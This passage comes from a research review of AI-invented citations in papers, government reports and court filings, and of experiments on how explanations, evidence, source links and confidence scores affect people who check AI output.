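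The gap probably arises because Topaz's team checked only references with an identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication), against the record behind it. They would have missed invented references without one. The other method may count too many, because it includes any increase in unmatched references unrelated to AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references for 2025 across four large collections of papers.

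### Suspicious references that are real

A failed search doesn't prove that a reference is invented. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) examined 113,588 references from computing education papers. They used software to match references with records in the digital library of the ACM, a large computing society, and inspected 828 whose listed authors seemed wrong.

| What the researchers found | References |
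|---|---|
| Correct in the published paper but garbled in the library's data | 229 |
| Error in the list of authors, most often a missing name | 225 |
| Acceptable variation on a real reference | 188 |
| Committee or working-group report, which people cite in many different ways | 150 |
| Typing error or unusual form of "et al." | 36 |

Repeated searches for the 225 references with author errors and another 239 whose titles had no match showed that only 30 of the 464 contained invented details. All 30 were in papers from 2025 or 2026.

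The other teams also had many false leads. Xu and colleagues searched extensively for the 2,530 citations that their software had flagged and confirmed that 1,301 were valid, but they could not trace 603. Only a tenth of the papers that Sakai and colleagues checked by hand contained an invented reference. A reviewer who treated every failed search as proof of fabrication would therefore mistake many real references for invented ones.

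An author can also cite a nonexistent work without using AI. Sakai and colleagues found one listed in Google Scholar, a search engine that many researchers use to collect references. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers that cited a real study under the same wrong title, and traced the mistake to the "cite" button on a website that hosts conference papers.

Such listings also make fabrications harder to confirm, because each paper that cites a nonexistent work can make it look more real. Zhao, Wang and colleagues accepted a reference as real if several papers had cited the same title, so they may have missed some fabrications that had already spread.

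### How an invented reference passes

Ansari sorted the 100 NeurIPS references into five types by their most obvious fault.

| Type | Number | Example | Why a reader might accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66 | A paper on using language models for financial forecasting, by invented authors in an invented journal | The title and journal sound plausible. |
| Partial corruption | 27 | Nine engineers who did publish together in 2020, with the wrong title, volume and pages | The names are familiar. |
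| Hijacked identifier | 4 | A paper on "few-shot learning" with the arXiv number of a different paper | The link opens a real paper. |
| Plausible title | 1 | A nonexistent article that fits the work of the researcher named as its author | The subject and author go together. |
| Unfilled placeholder | 2 | A paper by "Firstname Lastname and Others" | It should not pass even a quick reading. |

Most of these references could pass more than one quick check. Ansari gave each reference a second label for its next most obvious fault, and under that label 50 of the 66 completely fabricated references had a title that suited the field. Counting both labels, 33 of the 100 references had an identifier that led to the wrong paper.

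Ansari's claim that every reference combined several kinds of deception is weaker than it sounds, because the method required two labels for each reference. Also, one person did all the labelling, and the line between total and partial fabrication is not always clear.

A working link is a poor test of whether a reference is real. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* reports that GPT-4o invented 35 of the 176 references it supplied for reviews of mental health research. The model gave DOIs for 33 of the invented references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. A checker therefore has to confirm that the title, authors and DOI all belong to the same work.

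Searching for the title alone doesn't catch every fabricated reference either. In the computing education papers, 17 of the 30 invented references had a real paper's title but at least some false authors. One had the correct title, conference and DOI, but credited the paper to three prominent researchers who had not written it. Xu, Sakai and Zhao's teams all started by searching for titles, so they would have missed most references of this kind.

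Most affected papers also contain only one or two invented references, including 49 of the 53 NeurIPS papers and 2,564 of the 2,810 medical papers. The language-processing papers had a median of 39 references. If one of those 39 were invented, a reviewer who looked up five at random would have about a 13% chance of picking it.

### Whether peer review removes any

Counts of fabricated references in published papers leave out the ones that reviewers caught. To estimate how many reviewers remove, researchers need to see papers before and after review.

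Zhao, Wang and colleagues traced 2,241 biology preprints (papers posted before journal publication) to their published versions, which still contained 85.3% of the preprints' apparently invented references. Authors, reviewers and editors had removed only about one in seven.

This is the closest thing to a miss rate in these studies, but some of the unmatched references were probably real works missing from the databases, so it was right to keep them. The comparison also excludes preprints that journals rejected, perhaps partly because of their references.

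In two rounds of submissions in 2025, Sakai and colleagues found that 30% and 24% of the papers that authors had made public contained at least one citation with no match in the databases. Among papers accepted at the conferences linked to those rounds, the figures were 18% and 19%.

Reviewers may therefore have filtered out some of the affected papers, but the evidence is weak. The researchers did not check the submissions by hand, and most such citations in accepted papers turned out not to be invented. Only about one submission in six was public, and the conference figures include workshop papers, which do not all go through the same review. Reviewers may also have rejected careless papers for other reasons without noticing the references.

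arXiv's moderators also seem to filter out some invented references indirectly. They do not systematically check reference lists, but invented references were about 4.5 times as common in the manuscripts they rejected as in those they accepted. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that 79% of invented references still got through.

### Government reports and court filings

Fabricated references have also appeared in official documents. Ansari mentions the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report, which was published before anyone noticed its invented citations. The consultancy Deloitte Australia refunded A$98,000 after people found fabricated citations in a report it had written for the government. Reports like these lack the indexes that make scientific papers easy to search, so there are only lists of known cases. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes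 five cases in which AI-generated errors embarrassed governments.

In the best-known court case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 over a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). According to the judge's opinion, the airline's lawyers could not find several of the cases, and neither could the judge. When the judge demanded copies, the two sanctioned lawyers filed more text that ChatGPT had made up. They had to pay a $5,000 penalty.

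Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. It contained about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal data company. Hicks reports that most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

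The database includes warnings as well as penalties, so not every entry is a sanction. It leaves out fake citations that no court discussed, and nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text, so researchers can't calculate an error rate from the database.

### Why opponents and judges find them

An opposing lawyer usually has to look up the cases cited in a brief to argue that they don't apply, and finding that one doesn't exist helps their client. A judge also needs to read a case before relying on it. The lawyer who filed the brief has less incentive to check, because the invented case already supports the argument and checking takes time.

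This would also explain the difference between courts and journals. A peer reviewer can judge a paper's methods and results without opening most of the works it cites, and gains little by finding a false reference.

The check works less well when the opponent is careless too. Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, reports that a judge removed the lawyers from a case after learning that both had used AI to argue it.

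Knowing about the problem doesn't ensure that authors check. In April 2026, Alabama's highest court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to cite invented cases again, then did so in the next sentence, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. Some authors find their errors but don't disclose them. Vaquill describes a Colorado lawyer who discovered the false citations before a hearing and did not tell the judge. A former newspaper editor similarly left invented quotations in his blog posts after noticing them.

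Journals sometimes catch invented references before publication. Bove (2026) reports in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* that Topaz began his study after a journal questioned a reference in one of his manuscripts. An AI tool he used to polish the text had inserted the reference, and Topaz, who works on AI himself, had not noticed.

Publishers rarely correct fabricated references after publication. When Topaz searched, they had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of his co-authors works.

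### Practice and ability

Journals and conferences seldom ask reviewers to check whether references exist, so an invented reference may have been published because nobody looked it up, not because reviewers couldn't have detected it.

The placeholders in the NeurIPS papers support this objection. Any reader can see that "Firstname Lastname" is not an author, so the reviewers probably did not read that entry, unless the authors added it after review.

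In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 said they had never suspected a fake one. The researchers also asked 94 people who was mainly responsible for accurate citations, and 86 said the authors. The sample is small, but it suggests that most reviewers do not regard checking references as their job.

Checking references would also be demanding. Sixteen people took about a month to check the 2,530 citations that Xu and colleagues' software had flagged, or about an hour per citation if they worked full time. Most references take far less time because a search finds them immediately, but doubtful ones can require searching several databases and a conference's full proceedings. Denny and colleagues conclude that reviewers can't be expected to do this work.

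The objection applies less to authors and lawyers, who choose their citations and are responsible for them. But they also often fail to check them. In the same survey, 39 of 94 respondents said they pasted in reference data without checking it, and 13 of 75 AI users said they cited AI-suggested papers without reading them.

For people who rely on a published paper or a court filing, whether anyone checks the references matters more than how well people can spot false ones. But the counts don't measure how many invented references reviewers would catch if journals asked them to look. Researchers could test this by planting false references in papers and asking only some reviewers to verify the reference lists. Huang and colleagues planted invented references, among other errors, in their experiment with specialists, but the specialists checked sampled sentences, not whole reference lists.

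Sakai and colleagues believe that only people who know the cited literature closely could spot most invented references in a list without looking them up. This is plausible because the titles and names are usually convincing, but the researchers did not test it.

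## Experiments on giving checkers AI help

Few reviewers have time to look up every reference or claim. A language model could help by flagging suspect passages, supplying evidence about them, or just giving a verdict. This helps if people accept the model's correct advice and reject its mistakes. Researchers use the term "overreliance" for following a model when it is wrong.

### Critiques of summaries

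In an early test at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to write critiques of summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). Each summary covered one aspect of a passage of roughly 1,500–2,900 words, such as the setting of a story. The model wrote some of the summaries. People wrote the rest and deliberately included a hard-to-detect flaw in some of them.

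Annotators listed as many faults as they could find, with no time limit. Some also saw up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could adopt or edit. No annotator checked the same passage twice.

| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid faults listed per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Model-written summaries in which annotators listed a fault | 54% | 78% |
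| Average rating of model-written summaries (1–7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The deliberate flaws give the clearest result because the researchers knew what they were. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the faults that annotators listed to be valid when annotators had help, and 73% when they did not. This suggests that annotators did not list more faults in the model-written summaries simply by accepting bad critiques. But their lists were longer with help, so the number of invalid complaints still rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

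Even with help, annotators missed more than half of the deliberate flaws, and most of the additional faults they found were minor. Most of the model's critiques were about missing content, which people find hard to notice by themselves. The model was also trained on critiques from the same pool of annotators, so its critiques may have matched their standards unusually well.

Bedi and colleagues more recently tested whether software could help three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, find omissions in summaries. The software flagged sentences from medical records and conversations that a summary might have wrongly left out. "Coverage" of the omissions rose from 50.4% to 79.0%. The researchers did not record which flags the clinicians accepted, so the 79.0% includes every omission the software flagged and is the most the clinicians could have caught. The share that clinicians highlighted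 themselves rose by only 9.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

### Specialists reviewing an agent's verdicts

The largest gains come from the PhD students who checked research reports for Huang and colleagues. The students first labeled the claims alone, then went through three rounds of auditing with AI agents. In each round, an agent searched for evidence on every claim, then gave a verdict and a written justification. If its verdict differed from the existing label, the student compared the justifications for each and changed the label only if the agent's was stronger. The researchers told the students that both the agents and their own earlier labels contained mistakes, but not how accurate each agent was.

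| Round | Agent | Claims needing expert work | Share of total expert time | Accuracy on known-answer claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

By the end, 13 of the 143 claims with known answers had the wrong label. The specialists therefore missed at most 11% of the 120 planted errors, compared with 28–47% when they worked alone.

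The first audit shows how they responded to good and bad advice:

| Specialist's first verdict | Agent's verdict | Specialist's verdict after the audit | Share of known-answer claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |

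After the audit, the specialists were right 80.4% of the time, which was better than they had done alone and better than the agent's rate of about 73%. On the 63 claims where only one of the two had been right, the specialists ended up with the right answer 81% of the time. They accepted wrong verdicts from the agent on four claims and rejected them on 19 others.

The audit corrected none of the 16 claims that both the specialist and the agent had got wrong. This was almost inevitable, because a claim went back to the specialist only when the two disagreed. The specialist probably never looked at these claims again, although later agents could still dispute some of the labels.

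No comparison group rechecked its labels without an agent, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the agents and how much from spending longer on the same claims. The three audits added about half as much time as the specialists had spent working alone, and the specialists became more familiar with the reports as they went.

The first audit took about a third as long as the unaided round, and specialists corrected 32 of their 56 mistakes. They probably would not have corrected so many if they had spread that time over all 621 claims, so the agent seems to have helped considerably. It helped in two ways, by showing which labels were in doubt and by supplying evidence. To separate these effects, researchers could give one group a list of the disputed claims without verdicts or evidence, and another group only the extra time.

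When one agent audited another by comparing their verdicts, it was also more accurate than the other agent had been alone. Some of the specialists' gain may therefore come from comparing two separate checks of the same claim, whoever makes them.

### AI checkers compared with people working alone

If a model is a better checker than the people it assists, they might do best to accept its verdicts. In *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared their fact-checker SAFE with crowdworkers who had labeled claims in the FActScore biographies. SAFE's verdicts matched the crowdworkers' labels on 72% of the claims. In a random sample of 100 disagreements, the researchers judged SAFE right in 76.

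SAFE and the crowdworkers disagreed on 28% of all claims. Judging from this sample, SAFE was right in about 76% of those disagreements (21% of all claims), and the crowdworkers were right in at most 24% (7% of all claims). Their verdicts matched on the remaining claims, so SAFE was about 15 percentage points more accurate overall, or between 9 and 19 points after allowing for the size of the sample.

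The sample can't show how accurate SAFE or the crowdworkers were overall, because both could have been wrong about claims on which they agreed. The comparison also favored SAFE, which searched the web with Google, while the crowdworkers had compared the claims with Wikipedia. Some of the crowdworkers' "mistakes" may have been correct judgments about what Wikipedia supported. SAFE did poorly on research reports, so its advantage on biographies doesn't extend to every kind of text.

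In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave people and models the simpler task of choosing the better of two long factual answers. GPT-4o mini wrote both answers, and the researchers then planted errors in one. Three non-expert annotators chose the unaltered answer 76.8% of the time, excluding the 18% of judgments in which they called a tie.

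With a simple instruction, GPT-4o chose correctly 63% of the time, or 81% with a fact-checking tool based on SAFE. With a more detailed instruction, which told it to write its own answer for comparison, it chose correctly 78% of the time without the tool and 80% with it. Much of the models' advantage over people therefore came from how the researchers framed the task rather than from web searches. Choosing the better of two texts is also easier than finding the errors in one, because a guess is right half the time.

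### Evidence and verdicts

When a model is wrong, people who see its reasoning may do worse than people with no help. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 crowdworkers 20 claims each, half of them false. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. Some crowdworkers saw only the claims. Others also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation based on those passages, or both. Another group saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim.

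| Help given | Accuracy when ChatGPT's usual explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, participants were right 74% of the time with explanations, 73% with passages and 59% with no help. They took 1.0 minute per claim with explanations and 2.5 minutes with passages. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than chance. Adding the passages to the explanation did not reliably prevent this, although participants then took 2.7 minutes per claim, which suggests they read the passages.

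When participants did reject a wrong explanation, their most common reason was that it contradicted itself. One explanation called a claim about where Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried false, then gave details that confirmed it. A wrong explanation that was consistent with itself would lack this clue.

The more often the model is right, the more explanations help compared with passages. In this experiment, people were 8 percentage points more accurate with explanations than with passages when ChatGPT was right, and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations therefore give higher overall accuracy if the model is right more than about 70% of the time. ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly. If people responded in the same way to a model that was right 95% of the time, they would be 84% accurate with explanations and 78% with passages. With explanations, they would still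 accept most of the model's mistakes, which could matter more than average accuracy if those mistakes were serious.

Huang's specialists were much better at resisting wrong verdicts than these crowdworkers. The specialists knew the subject and had reached their own verdicts before seeing the agent's. Research cited in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) suggests that making people decide first can reduce overreliance. But the two experiments differed in too many ways to show which of these advantages mattered most.

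Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, separated the effects of evidence and verdicts more carefully. Their fact-checking model searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned from them, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of this output while checking sentences from Gemini's answers. The main results cover 280 sentences with low confidence scores, for which only 60.5% of the model's verdicts were correct.

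When raters saw only the search results and quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the model had judged correctly and did not fall on sentences it had judged wrongly (64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided). When they also saw the model's reasoning and verdicts, their accuracy reached 86% where the model was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong, despite several warnings that the output could be misleading.

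Quotations may still be useful when a model's conclusion from them is wrong, because readers can draw their own. Search results without selected quotations made no significant difference, and neither did showing two opposing cases side by side.

In the best arrangement, Jain and colleagues kept the model's verdict when the model was confident and otherwise used a majority vote of raters who had seen the evidence. This was 91.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the model alone and 89.3% when the raters had no help.

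In a later experiment with more practiced raters, evidence no longer helped significantly, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made raters less accurate. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. This gain suggests that some of the improvement in Huang's specialists could also have come from practice.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with GPT-5 mini. People saw the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the model's 37.7%. They gained 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and had no significant gain where it was wrong, so they were mostly adopting its correct answers rather than catching its mistakes.

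### Source links

Links to sources also give people evidence, but only if they open them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI system. Half of these answers were wrong.

| Shown with the AI's answer | People's accuracy when the AI was right | People's accuracy when it was wrong |
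|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Source links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and source links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

When the AI was wrong, checkers' accuracy was low partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Source links alone helped checkers whether the AI was right or wrong, but adding an explanation removed most of that benefit when the AI was wrong.

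Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people were right 37.0% of the time if they opened a link and 24.2% if they did not. More careful people may be more likely to open links, which could explain some of the difference. The links were real and generally accurate, but invented or irrelevant ones could do more harm than good. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) found that citing sources increased people's trust in answers to factual and technical questions, which is a problem if readers trust a link without opening it.

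Three of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People rejected the AI's answer more often in these cases, but still accepted it 70% of the time. As in the reading experiments, having both statements on the page was often not enough. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to highlight such contradictions, but did not test this.

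### Confidence scores and highlights

A confidence score is easier to use than a source, but gives the reader nothing to check. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, a combination of icons and cautious or confident wording, or nothing.

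People rated correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy on average and incorrect ones 3.63, even though one incorrect answer recommended watering a snake plant every day. Answers shown with high confidence scores averaged 3.77 and those with low scores 3.62. The researchers had assigned the scores regardless of whether the answer was correct, so the scores could not help people find errors. But people responded only slightly to them, which limits how much even an accurate score could help. No way of showing confidence or sources produced significantly different accuracy ratings from the others or from showing nothing.

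People also disagree about what a confidence score means. In interviews for the same project, some interviewees took it to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was accurate. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check again.

Highlighting shows a checker where to look, but it did not make the *LONGEVAL* annotators more accurate. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) compared six ways of displaying how factual different parts of an answer were. Participants rated their trust higher with all six and rated the answer easier to check with three, but these ratings do not measure how many errors they found. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also led people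 to reject more correct answers. An editor who used such highlights might catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

Highlighting supporting facts can also make a wrong answer look well supported. As a possible remedy, *HoT* (2025) tested having a second language model rate its confidence in each highlight. The model gave high confidence to 79.2% of the highlights in correct answers and 73.0% of those in incorrect ones, so most highlights would look reliable to a reader whether or not the answer was right. Low ratings were more informative, since the model gave them to 6.0% of the highlights in correct answers and 13.8% of those in incorrect ones.

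Readers may also assume that unmarked text is sound. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), which describes a tool for highlighting fallacies in web pages, calls this the "implied truth effect", a term from research on misinformation warnings. One of the tool's users raised this concern, though the researchers did not measure how often it happened. The risk is greater when the software misses many errors, as the LLM judge in Cecil and Freedman's medical audit did. Researchers could measure the effect by planting errors in both highlighted and unhighlighted passages, then comparing how many errors people catch in the unhighlighted passages with and without the highlights.
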